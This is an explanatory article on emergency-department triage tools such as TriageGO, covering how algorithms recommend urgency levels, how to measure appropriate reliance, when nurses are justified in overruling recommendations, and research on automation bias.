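# Overruling algorithmic recommendations in triage: deference, override and accountability

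## Triage and the forms that algorithmic advice takes

Triage is the rapid sorting of patients by urgency when more people need care than a service can treat at once. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival, with little information, and assigns a triage level, an urgency category that determines the order and often the place of care. In some departments, the nurse now also sees a recommendation, either a triage level or an alert, that an algorithm has computed from the patient's data. She can defer to the recommendation, adopting it whether or not she believes it, or overrule it. Either choice can help or harm that patient and others waiting. The debate over these systems concerns when nurses should defer and when they should overrule, and who is accountable for the harm when they choose badly.

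Other services triage too. Ambulance dispatchers rank emergency calls, and telephone advice lines direct callers to an emergency department, an urgent-care clinic or a family doctor. Screeners at child-protection hotlines similarly decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect need an investigation, and how soon. Hospitals have the most developed triage scales, though, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

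### How a five-level scale works

The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint policy statement with the Emergency Nurses Association, defines triage as a rapid evaluation of acuity that sets the order in which staff should see patients, where they should see them, or both. It supports using a validated scale, such as the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) cites a 2019 finding that 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

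The nurse works through four decision points in order and stops as soon as one of the first two settles the matter.

- A: does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction? If so, the level is 1.
- B: is this a high-risk situation, is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
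- C: how many kinds of resource will the patient need before staff can admit, discharge or transfer them? None gives level 5, one gives level 4, and two or more give level 3.
- D: are the vital signs worrying? For an adult the warning values are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Any of them should make the nurse reconsider and perhaps choose a more urgent level.

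At point C, a blood count and an electrolyte test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Crutches, tablets and a tetanus shot do not count as resources. So the scale measures danger at its top levels and expected workload at its bottom levels. Danger and workload can differ, which matters when someone later has to judge whether a level was correct.

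Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI does not set a waiting time for any level. The Emergency Nurses Association also warns against letting conditions in the department affect the score. Colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because there are no beds. The handbook describes this practice as dangerous, because a level 2 patient remains at level 2 even if they have to wait.

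### Undertriage and overtriage

A nurse undertriages a patient by assigning a less urgent level than the case requires, and overtriages by assigning a more urgent one. In the largest count, *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) used health records to classify 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses had undertriaged 3.3% of them and overtriaged 28.9%. Among patients who later had a life-stabilizing intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in level 1 or 2. The adjusted risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for white patients. These visits predate the current version of the Emergency Severity Index, which dropped two questions at decision point B to help nurses recognize level 2 patients.

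Undertriage harms the patient who is assigned too low a level of urgency. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) links it to delayed critical care and a higher risk of death. Overtriage does comparatively little harm to the patient concerned, perhaps some needless tests and a larger bill, and mainly harms other patients. Sax told the trade journalist Dorothy Brooks, in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, that when too many low-acuity patients enter the main stream of the department, sicker people wait longer for a room. In the same article, Sax concedes that researchers do not yet know how much mistriage changes outcomes, and she suspects that in many cases it may matter little.

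This difference affects how a careful nurse reads a recommendation. Moving one patient up looks safe because nobody can identify the person who waits longer as a result. If every nurse in a department reasons this way, the department ends up with no real order of priority.

The ESI also assigns many patients to its middle level. Hinson and Levin (2023), writing in the magazine *ACEP Now*, put the share of patients at level 3 at 50 to 70%, and these patients wait longest and have the least certain course. Hinson and Levin argue that a healthy 20-year-old and a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, both with chest pain and similar vital signs, would get level 3 and the same priority, although their risks differ greatly. They propose sorting patients by the risk of a bad outcome, and they helped build a tool that does so.

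### From arrival data to a recommended level

The tool, TriageGO, was developed at Johns Hopkins University, where it replaced the ESI in the developers' own department in 2017. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in three other emergency departments in one US health system, which adopted it between 2021 and 2023. The account is the developers' own. The parent company of the commercial product's maker funded the work, and Levin and colleagues disclose that two of them are entitled to royalties.

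The process begins with what the nurse already collects. She enters the patient's age and sex, how the patient arrived, the chief complaint, and five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure. The software adds active medical problems from the electronic record. As she moves to the next screen, machine-learning models trained on that hospital's past visits turn these inputs into three probabilities:

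- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care;
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next;
- admission to hospital.

Thresholds then convert the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to help choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. Even if neither of the two chest-pain patients crossed the upper threshold, the older one's higher chance of admission could keep him at level 3 while the younger one dropped to level 4 or 5 and went to a fast-track area.

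Choosing a threshold is partly a value judgment, which data alone cannot settle. In a hypothetical example, a department sends everyone with at least a 5% risk of needing critical care to level 2. Raising the cut-off to 10% would shorten the urgent queue and speed care for those still in it. But patients with a risk between 5% and 10% would wait longer, and if the estimates are accurate, at least one in twenty of them would become critically ill. A nurse who overrules the tool may agree with its risk estimate but prefer a different threshold.

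Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language. The explanation is based on Shapley values, a technique that calculates how much each input raised or lowered the predicted risk. She can then accept the level or enter another, which Levin and colleagues describe as full autonomy. But Hinson told Brooks that most hospitals using the tool let the nurse go only one level above or below the recommendation. Under that rule, a nurse who sees a 4 but believes the patient is a 2 can only change it to a 3.

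Tools of this kind are no longer rare. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, identifies forty empirical studies of them, covering methods from conventional machine learning to generative models.

### Ways of putting advice in front of a clinician

The same prediction can reach the nurse in several forms, and the form affects what it means to follow or overrule it.

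The lightest form of advice is the alert. The nurse assigns a level as usual, and the system interrupts only when something looks wrong. The Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA's Triage Offerings* describes KATE, a product of the association's commercial partner Mednition, as notifying nurses of anomalies that "merit a second look". Most patients generate no alert, and a nurse may come to treat the absence of one as approval of the level she chose.

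TriageGO shows a recommendation for every patient, beside the field where the nurse enters her own level. Because she sees the recommendation first, a matching entry does not show whether she reached that level unaided or adopted the system's. Having the nurse record a level before the recommendation appears, and letting her revise it afterwards, solves this problem. This takes some extra time, but it preserves her unaided judgment, which is needed to determine how far the system changed her decisions.

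In a fourth arrangement, the system's answer stands unless somebody objects. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a prototype for mass-casualty chemical incidents that comes close to this. Patients give information at a kiosk, and the software proposes a category for each: exit, monitor or urgent. A nurse then scans the patient's barcode and agrees or disagrees, but has to write a reason only when disagreeing. The reason is useful to whoever reviews the case, but writing it makes overruling slower than agreeing when time is short.

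Lastly, a department can have a senior nurse or physician make a second check when the nurse's rating differs from the system's, or when the nurse wants to downgrade a patient the system has marked urgent. This takes scarce staff time, and it works only if the second clinician assesses the patient independently.

### Four outcomes and appropriate reliance

In each of these arrangements, the clinician may follow a correct recommendation, follow a wrong one, overrule a correct one, or overrule a wrong one. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and overruling wrong ones.

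An invented example with 100 patients, 20 of them true emergencies, shows how to measure it. The example uses only two triage levels, urgent and able to wait, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Patient | System recommends | Number | Nurse follows | Nurse overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Urgent (correct) | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Emergency | Can wait (wrong) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Not an emergency | Urgent (wrong) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
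| Not an emergency | Can wait (correct) | 72 | 67 | 5 |
| All | | 100 | 87 | 13 |

The first three measures describe the system alone. Its sensitivity, the share of true emergencies it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-emergencies it leaves unflagged, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its urgent flags that are correct, is 16 out of 24, or 67%.

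Positive predictive value depends on how common emergencies are. If the same system were used in a department where emergencies make up 5% of patients, it would flag 40 of the 50 emergencies in every 1,000 arrivals. At the same specificity, it would also flag 95 of the other 950 patients. Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, would be correct, so a nurse there would see more than two false alarms for every correct one.

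Overall accuracy can mislead for a related reason. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 80 of the 100 patients in the table but useless for triage. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the same point about software that looks for rare cells in bone marrow.

Two further numbers describe how appropriately the nurse relied on the system. The system was correct for 88 patients, and she followed it for 82 of them, or 93%. It was wrong for 12, and she overruled it for 7 of them, or 58%. Both figures would be 100% if her reliance were perfectly appropriate. The overall agreement rate of 87% does not show how appropriate her reliance was, because a nurse could agree with the system equally often but overrule it only when it was right. Of her 13 overrulings, 7 were justified, a little over half.

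The nurse's overrides help patients only modestly. If she had always deferred to the system, 88 people would have been sorted correctly, and with her overrides the figure is 89. She caught two emergencies that the system had missed but missed one that it had caught. She also cancelled five false alarms and created five of her own. If her overrides had been slightly less skilful, she would have done worse than the system alone.

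On a five-level triage scale, a nurse can overrule a wrong recommendation and still undertriage the patient. This happens if the system recommends 4, the nurse enters 3 and the case required 2.

### What makes a level "correct"

The table took the true state of each patient as given. In practice somebody has to establish it, and the available methods disagree.

One way to establish the correct triage level is to ask experts. In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students*, panels of three emergency physicians set the correct level for each of 150 written cases by majority vote. Each of the three scales had its own panel, so the correct level was defined only relative to a scale. The panels agreed well, but they were judging standardized written cases rather than real patients. Gitau, again drawing on bone-marrow diagnosis, objects to majority votes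 in general because they hide the fact that a case was borderline. Losing that information is a serious problem for anyone judging a nurse's decision to overrule a recommendation, because two competent people would be expected to differ on a borderline case.

A second method is to check what happened to the patient afterwards. Death and intensive care can be misleading measures because good treatment can prevent them. Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues (2023), in *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, point out that a missed anaphylactic shock will not count as a failure if timely treatment kept the patient out of intensive care. Effective early treatment of sepsis can likewise make the top priority look mistaken. They asked 18 Swedish triage experts to judge 68 possible outcomes, and the experts approved 49, including emergency airway surgery and massive transfusion.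 The experts rejected admission to a ward more clearly than almost any other outcome, which the researchers think is probably because many admissions are not time-critical. Yet *Validation of a Modified Triage Scale in a Norwegian Pediatric Emergency Department* uses hospitalization as its primary outcome, and TriageGO uses the probability of admission to separate its lower levels. The Swedish experts were judging outcomes for the two highest priorities, so their verdict does not refute TriageGO's design, but it shows how little agreement there is on which outcomes to use.

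Counting resources is a third method, and it suits the lower half of the ESI. But studies differ in what they count as a resource. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* counted any medication, laboratory test or X-ray, while an earlier study with contrary results counted CT scans and specialist consultations.

Some researchers combine the methods. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) compared the levels nurses assigned at a Brazilian hospital with those the treating physicians entered at the end of each visit, when they knew which resources had been used and how the patient had fared. This is a sensible way to assess a triage system, but a harsher test of the nurses, who had none of that information.

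Different measures of urgency can give conflicting results for the same patient. Suppose someone arrives unresponsive with very low blood sugar, receives intravenous glucose, recovers and goes home. This patient is level 1 under the ESI's rules, and the Emergency Nurses Association adds that the likelihood of discharge should not affect the level. The same patient would count as not urgent if urgency were judged by admission or death, and as level 4 if it were judged only by the number of resources used, since the intravenous drug is the only one.

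A nurse trained on the ESI may therefore choose a different level from TriageGO's even when her assessment of the patient is consistent with the tool's prediction. For example, a healthy young adult with a cut that needs stitches and a wrist that needs an X-ray is level 3 on the ESI, because the patient needs two resources, but a tiny chance of admission could lead the tool to recommend 4 or 5. If the nurse enters 3, a reviewer who applies the ESI will credit her with correcting the system, while one who looks at admissions will record that she overruled a correct recommendation.

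## When overruling a recommendation is justified

A nurse who overrules a recommendation does not know how the patient will fare or which standard a later reviewer will apply. Whether her decision is justified depends on what she had reason to believe at the time, not on the outcome. A simple test from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, weighs the probability that the patient is critically ill against the harms of the two possible mistakes.

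### The threshold rule

Suppose the system has placed a patient at level 3 and the nurse is considering level 2. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is critically ill. If she raises the level and the patient is not critically ill, the needless upgrade has a cost, $C_{over}$, made up largely of other people's longer waits. If she leaves the level alone and the patient is critically ill, the missed emergency has a cost, $C_{under}$, which is the harm done by the delay. The expected cost of upgrading is then $(1-p) \times C_{over}$, and the expected cost of not upgrading is $p \times C_{under}$. Upgrading is the better choice when its expected cost is the lower of the two, which happens when

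$$p > \frac{C_{over}}{C_{over} + C_{under}}$$

The probability of an emergency needed to justify an upgrade depends only on how bad a missed emergency is relative to a needless upgrade. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 10 times it is about 9%, and at 50 times about 2%.

The ratio is partly a value judgment and partly a guess about how much harm mistriage does. A needless upgrade does more harm when every bed is full, so the rule would then require stronger evidence for an upgrade. But the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses not to let conditions in the department affect the triage level. A department could resolve this conflict by setting one ratio in advance for all shifts, which would also stop nurses from each applying their own.

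### A sign the system did not receive

In a hypothetical department, 2% of the patients whom the system places at level 3 turn out to need critical care. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so level 3 is right if the nurse knows nothing more about the patient. But she then notices that the patient's skin is grey and clammy, and nobody enters skin colour into the software. Suppose this sign is ten times as common among level 3 patients who need critical care as among those who do not, which means its likelihood ratio is 10.

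To update the probability, she converts it to odds. A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by 10 gives 20 to 98, which is a probability of 20/118, or about 17%. She should overrule the system and enter level 2.

Another patient at level 3 looks short of breath. The system has already used breathing rate and oxygen saturation to move up most of the patients whose breathlessness reflected something serious. Among those still at level 3, looking breathless is only 1.5 times as common in the critically ill as in the others. The odds that this patient is critically ill become 3 to 98, or about 3%, so she should leave the level alone.

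The table shows what would happen if she upgraded everyone with each sign. It counts costs in units of one needless upgrade.

| Per 1,000 patients at level 3 | Grey, clammy skin | Looks breathless |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients with the sign | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Other patients with the sign | 49 of 980 | 196 of 980 |
| Probability of critical illness, given the sign | 17% | 3% |
| Harm avoided by upgrading | 200 | 120 |
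| Cost of needless upgrades | 49 | 196 |

She does not need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless upgrade. Upgrading the patient with grey skin is right as long as a miss is more than about 5 times as bad. For the breathless patient, a miss would have to be more than about 33 times as bad.

The same rule applies when a clinician wants to assign a less urgent level than the system recommends. Suppose the system recommends level 2 for a man with a heart rate of 128 and estimates his risk of critical illness at 8%. He had just run in from the car park, and after five minutes' rest his heart rate is 84. If a drop like this is only 0.3 times as common in critically ill patients as in others, his risk falls to about 2.5% and level 3 is justified. If the system had estimated his risk at 20%, the same drop would lower it to about 7%, and he should stay at level 2.

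This holds even if the system is more accurate than the nurse on average, as it may well be. When she sees the grey skin, she has both that sign and the system's prediction, and the two together are better than the prediction alone. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* goes too far in holding that performance across a test population supports no inference about an individual case. The 2% in the example is such an inference, and it is a good one until the nurse learns something that sets this patient apart from the others at level 3.

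The nurse may also learn of a flaw in the system. In the talk *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote (2020) describes an algorithm that US health services used widely to predict patients' needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, largely because the algorithm relied on past health costs and Black patients had had less access to care. That algorithm was not a triage tool, but a triage system could have the same flaw. If its "2%" really meant 5% for some group, those patients would already be above the threshold before the nurse noticed anything else about them. Correcting the system would be better than leaving each nurse to adjust for the flaw, but until someone corrects it, a nurse who knows of the flaw has a good reason to overrule.

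### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The forecaster should abandon the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula doesn't take broken legs into account.

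Meehl still valued formulas, and he thought real broken legs were rare. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The example suggests why, since a broken leg is easy to recognise, almost certain to keep someone at home, and unrelated to the facts already in the formula. Few signs at a triage desk are like that. Clinicians can easily mistake a patient who looks breathless for a broken-leg case, because people tend to double-count information that the system also has.

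One safeguard is for the nurse to name the fact that changed her mind and check whether the system received it. This is difficult when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is in trouble before she can say why, though her hunch may well carry information. With a starting risk of 2% and an upgrade threshold of 4.8%, a hunch would justify an upgrade if it were about two and a half times as common with critically ill patients as with others. That ratio has to measure what the hunch adds to the system's inputs, and the nurse cannot estimate it reliably unless somebody has recorded her hunches and what happened to the patients.

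### Deferring to the system

Philosophers have mostly asked whose verdict should prevail when a clinician and a system disagree. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, sort the answers into deferring, overruling and seeking a second human opinion. The arguments are about physicians' diagnoses and treatment choices, so applying them to triage is an extrapolation.

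Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give the most demanding argument for deference. In outline, it runs:

1. AI systems will, arguably before long, surpass human practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge.
2. A practitioner has a duty, both as someone seeking the truth and as a professional, to be guided by the superior source.
3. She will therefore have a prima facie obligation to align her verdicts with the system's, meaning one that holds unless something weightier defeats it.

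Bjerring and Busch do not welcome this conclusion, because they fear that following such systems would undermine patient-centred medicine when neither practitioner nor patient could understand how the system reached its answer. They also accept that a practitioner's know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system. Pozzi and colleagues object to the word "excused" because it implies that the clinician must still justify every departure.

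The second premise is the larger difficulty because it treats the clinician and the system as rivals and picks the better one. The nurse who has seen the patient's grey skin also has the system's prediction, and if she simply adopted it, she would be ignoring what she saw. Deference is justified only if the system already has all the relevant information she has, or if she combines the two so badly that her corrections do more harm than good. Meehl worried about the second possibility, which argument alone cannot settle.

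A more modest argument for deferring assumes only that the clinician and the system are equals. In his talk, Grote imagines a clinician who is 80% confident that a spot on a patient's back is disease X, while an algorithm that has examined an image of it diagnoses disease Y, also with 80% confidence. Grote and Berens (2020), in the paper of the same title, treat such cases as peer disagreement, meaning a conflict between two equally competent parties. The clinician has little evidence to settle it, because she cannot ask the algorithm how it reached its diagnosis. But its developers have probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts, and she is only one. Deferring therefore "would seem like a reasonable choice", in a phrase that Pozzi and colleagues quote.

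Grote and Berens are hard to count as advocates of deference, though, since the talk lists automatic deference among the problems that medical algorithms create. Deferring is psychologically tempting, institutions may press for it, and it lets clinicians avoid being held accountable. Grote compares such deference to defensive medicine, in which an expert believes one option is better but chooses the other to protect herself.

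If the two parties really are equals, they could also compromise. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to do this by adding the clinician's probability for each diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescaling the totals. If each party in Grote's example gives the remaining 20% to the other's diagnosis, the pooled probability of each diagnosis is 50%.

Pooling goes wrong when one party has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose the nurse sees a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 in a patient whose risk the system puts at 2%. Her updated figure is 5.8%, which already includes the system's estimate. Averaging it with the 2% gives 3.9%, so the patient would stay at level 3 even though the correct figure is above the threshold.

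Deference takes no time, which is a great advantage at a triage desk, and it is right for the many patients about whom the nurse has nothing to add. But a triage system works from a few measurements and a short complaint, while the nurse can see and talk to the patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that published claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and Grote notes that the underlying studies took place in unrealistic settings. The premise that AI performs better is therefore less secure in real triage than published studies suggest.

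### Overruling what cannot be verified

Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that a physician can take professional responsibility for a recommendation only if she is convinced of it and could justify it to the patient or a third party. An opaque system offers a record of accuracy but no reasons for its output. If that output contradicts her conclusion and she can neither confirm nor refute it, she could not defend recommending it. Applied generally, this argument implies that a clinician should overrule any conflicting output she cannot verify.

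Funer thinks that when a recommendation conflicts with a physician's judgment, the physician should first re-examine her own view. He would accept opaque recommendations, used much like clinical guidelines, for decisions that depend mainly on medical facts. He demands more insight into the system's reasoning the more a decision depends on the patient's values, as in decisions about life-sustaining treatment.

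Funer's main opponent is the ethicist Alex John London, who points out that doctors used aspirin for decades without understanding how it worked and still do not fully understand lithium. London argues that if good evidence that a drug works is enough to justify using it, good evidence that an algorithm is accurate should be enough too. Funer replies that a patient can at least question a physician about her reasons. This is a fair reply where the two have time to talk about treatment, but it carries less weight in triage. A nurse can give an intelligible reason for following an opaque recommendation by saying that the tool has a good record with similar patients and that she saw nothing it had missed. Whether that reason also discharges her responsibility is a separate question of accountability.

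The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have issued similar guidance. These documents support overruling less than they appear to, because a power to overrule is compatible with almost any view of when to use it, including the view that a clinician should nearly always defer. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such documents leave the user to work out when overruling is appropriate.

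The intuition that a physician's judgment should prevail over an algorithm's is widespread. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 respondents agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

Applying the rule strictly at a triage desk would remove most of the system's value. In the few minutes she has, a nurse cannot verify a prediction that a patient will need intensive care, so she would enter her own triage level whenever she disagreed with the system. Those disagreements are the only cases in which the system could have corrected her. Overriding it each time would harm patients, because unaided nurses undertriage many who are critically ill, as the Californian count by Sax and colleagues showed.

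Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of overruling a correct system with a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England, in which a ride seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerized safety system. That system was neither medical nor AI, and Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined the harm from overruling a correct medical AI.

The nurse can, however, check the inputs. If someone entered an oxygen saturation of 98% when the monitor showed 88%, the recommendation is based on incorrect data. Checking takes seconds, and the right response to an error is to correct the entry and run the software again.

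### Asking a second person

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, want hospitals to use diagnostic systems without leaving the physician alone with a conflict she cannot resolve. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A second physician's opinion carries the same weight as the first, because both come from qualified peers working with the same evidence.
2. When the two disagree, the physician in charge must justify her decision, and they can settle the matter by exchanging reasons.
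3. A diagnostic system does not give reasons in this sense or respond to them. Techniques that show which inputs mattered most still leave the physician to supply the interpretation.
4. She therefore cannot responsibly dismiss the system's contrary diagnosis, and she cannot responsibly adopt it either.

Kempt and Nagel conclude that a conflict between the physician's diagnosis and the system's "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician", and call this the rule of disagreement. To support it, they imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a contrary diagnosis, then dies before the two can discuss it. In their view, the physician may not simply adopt that diagnosis, because nobody is left to explain it or take responsibility for it. If the system agrees with the physician, they require nothing further.

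In *Agree to disagree*, a commentary on the proposal, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object to this last provision, arguing that the burden of proof should be the same whether the physician and the system agree or disagree. Pozzi and colleagues develop the objection by arguing that the two may agree for different reasons and both be wrong, in which case the agreement makes a mistaken physician more confident.

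In the invented department of 100 patients described earlier, the nurse and the system disagreed about 13 patients, and under the rule a second person would have reviewed all of them. But only one of the three emergencies finally recorded as able to wait was among those 13. In the other two cases, the nurse followed the system's wrong recommendation, so the rule would not have sent them for review.

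The rule also requires the clinician to form her own opinion first. In a blog post about the paper, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a physician could fit her diagnosis to the machine's. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using a system that only responds to a diagnosis she has already made. A triage tool that displays its level before the clinician chooses hers removes this safeguard, and there may be no disagreement to trigger the second opinion.

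Time is the other obstacle. Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule sacrifices some of the speed of automated diagnosis and does not relieve a shortage of experts, and they exempt places where no doctor is available. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* likewise describes second-physician review as resource-intensive. In the invented department, a colleague would have to leave other work for 13 patients in every 100. That may be tolerable on a quiet morning but impossible on a winter evening, when mistriage probably does the most harm. A department could limit the check to cases where the nurse wants to go below the system's level, which would reduce the number to 6 in every 100.

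Asking the patient to choose is not an adequate way to settle a disagreement between a clinician and an algorithm. Patients can rarely judge which is right, and the triage level also determines how long other people wait, so the decision is not the patient's alone.

### Where a disagreement comes from

Pozzi and colleagues reject the assumption that either the clinician or the algorithm must prevail when they disagree. In their example, a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Mortality from untreated acute embolism can be as high as 30%, but clots in the smallest arteries may not always need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines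 do not settle whether to treat this patient.

In a hypothetical case, a system called PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. It recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr. Parker prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

If Dr. Parker defers to PE-TER, she ignores what she has learned in person, that the patient is stable and worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. If she overrules it, she discards what it draws from the records of many similar patients. Consulting a second physician would take time and might add to the disagreement by producing a third recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might instead reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries less risk of bleeding than the full dose and which they count as neither deferring nor overruling.

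Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response to a disagreement like the one between PE-TER and Dr. Parker depends on its source. The clinician and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or apply different standards of acceptable risk. The disagreement may also be about values. PE-TER's recommendation and Dr. Parker's judgment could both be cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. Because the sources vary so much, Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement.

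Pozzi and colleagues are right that a rule about who wins is too crude. But their argument is weaker against the threshold rule, which also separates evidence from values. Under that rule, Dr. Parker's knowledge of the patient's condition would change the probabilities, while the patient's fear of bleeding would change how bad each error would be. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that anyone can quantify such harms without much context, and that doubt applies to $C_{under}$ as well. Still, a rough figure is often enough, since the patient with grey skin should move up whether a miss is 6 or 60 times as bad as a needless upgrade.

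Their remedy is harder to apply to triage than their account of the problem. Drug treatment allows intermediate doses and durations, but a triage nurse must immediately choose one of five levels. Choosing a level between the nurse's own and the algorithm's can be the worst option, because it may still leave a critically ill patient in the waiting room.

A better way to keep such a disagreement open is to enter the safer level for the moment and look for more evidence. If the nurse and the system differ over a patient's condition, repeating the blood pressure or asking one more question may settle it within a minute or two. If she leaves the patient at level 3 despite some unease, she can set a time to reassess. But more measurements won't resolve a disagreement about how much risk justifies a more urgent level. A nurse who accepts the system's estimate but wants a lower threshold may be right,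 but the threshold should be settled in a policy meeting.

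## Automation bias, or following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the available evidence warrants. For example, a triage system may place a patient at level 3 when the nurse can see that the patient's skin is grey and clammy, which is good reason to overrule the system. If she enters level 3 anyway because the screen shows it, she displays automation bias. This is true even if level 3 turns out to be right, because the bias lies in how she weighed the evidence.

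Researchers detect the bias mainly through two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as starting treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, after a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the invented department of 100 patients, the nurse followed five wrong recommendations. If the software had shown only alerts, the three false alarms she acted on would be commission errors, and the two emergencies she left waiting would be omission errors.

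Omission errors are harder to catch than commission errors because no message appears for the nurse to compare with the patient in front of her. A tool that recommends a level for every patient blurs the distinction between the two. A nurse who accepts level 4 for a patient who needed level 2 has acted on wrong advice, but the harm comes from care the patient did not get.

### When following an error is not bias

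Complacency is a failure to check. A nurse who stops looking closely at patients because no alert has appeared is complacent, and she will probably make omission errors. But someone can check thoroughly, see a sign that contradicts the recommendation and still discount it, which is automation bias without complacency. Alberdi (2009), a review covering alerting tools that give non-binding advice, treats complacency, automation bias and trust as related concepts.

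Anchoring occurs when a starting value pulls a later estimate towards it, whatever the value's source. A colleague's handwritten 4 could draw a nurse towards level 4, just as a 4 on the screen could. To show that automation makes a difference, an experimenter has to give all participants the same advice but tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from a computer.

Reasonable reliance also fails sometimes. In the hypothetical department where 20 of every 1,000 level 3 patients need critical care, 10 of those 20 have grey, clammy skin. A nurse who upgrades only the patients with that sign still leaves 10 critically ill patients at level 3. Leaving them there is right on the evidence she has, because the risk among patients without the sign is about 1%, well below the 4.8% threshold. Afterwards, each of the 10 cases will look like a nurse following a wrong recommendation,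 though none involved bias.

One case in which a nurse followed a wrong recommendation is weak evidence of automation bias. Even if she would have been right without the system, relying on it may have been sensible. Suppose she is right in 80% of doubtful cases and the system in 90%, their errors are independent, and she cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong. If she always defers, then in every 100 doubtful cases she loses 8 correct answers and gains 18. A reviewer who sees only the 8 will conclude that the system misled her. To establish bias, the reviewer would have to know what contrary evidence she had and how much weight it deserved.

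### Flight simulators in the 1990s

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers were taking over tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined the term as errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition is narrower than one based on the weight of evidence, because it covers only errors caused by a heuristic, or mental shortcut.

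In one study, pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, where computer displays replace many of the traditional dials, flew simulated scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Attempts to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. That analysis came after the fact, and it may only show that careful pilots are more likely to report feeling accountable.

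Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If the same happens in hospitals, a nurse who explains why she accepted a recommendation may sincerely describe confirming signs that the patient never had.

In a later experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some participants in a simulated flight task had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and made recommendations. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants without it outperformed those who had it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and those with the computer had a far lower response rate than those who relied on the instruments alone. This is more damaging to the case for automation than evidence that people follow bad advice, because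 participants performed worse with the aid than without it. However, the simulator was basic and the participants were not trained pilots.

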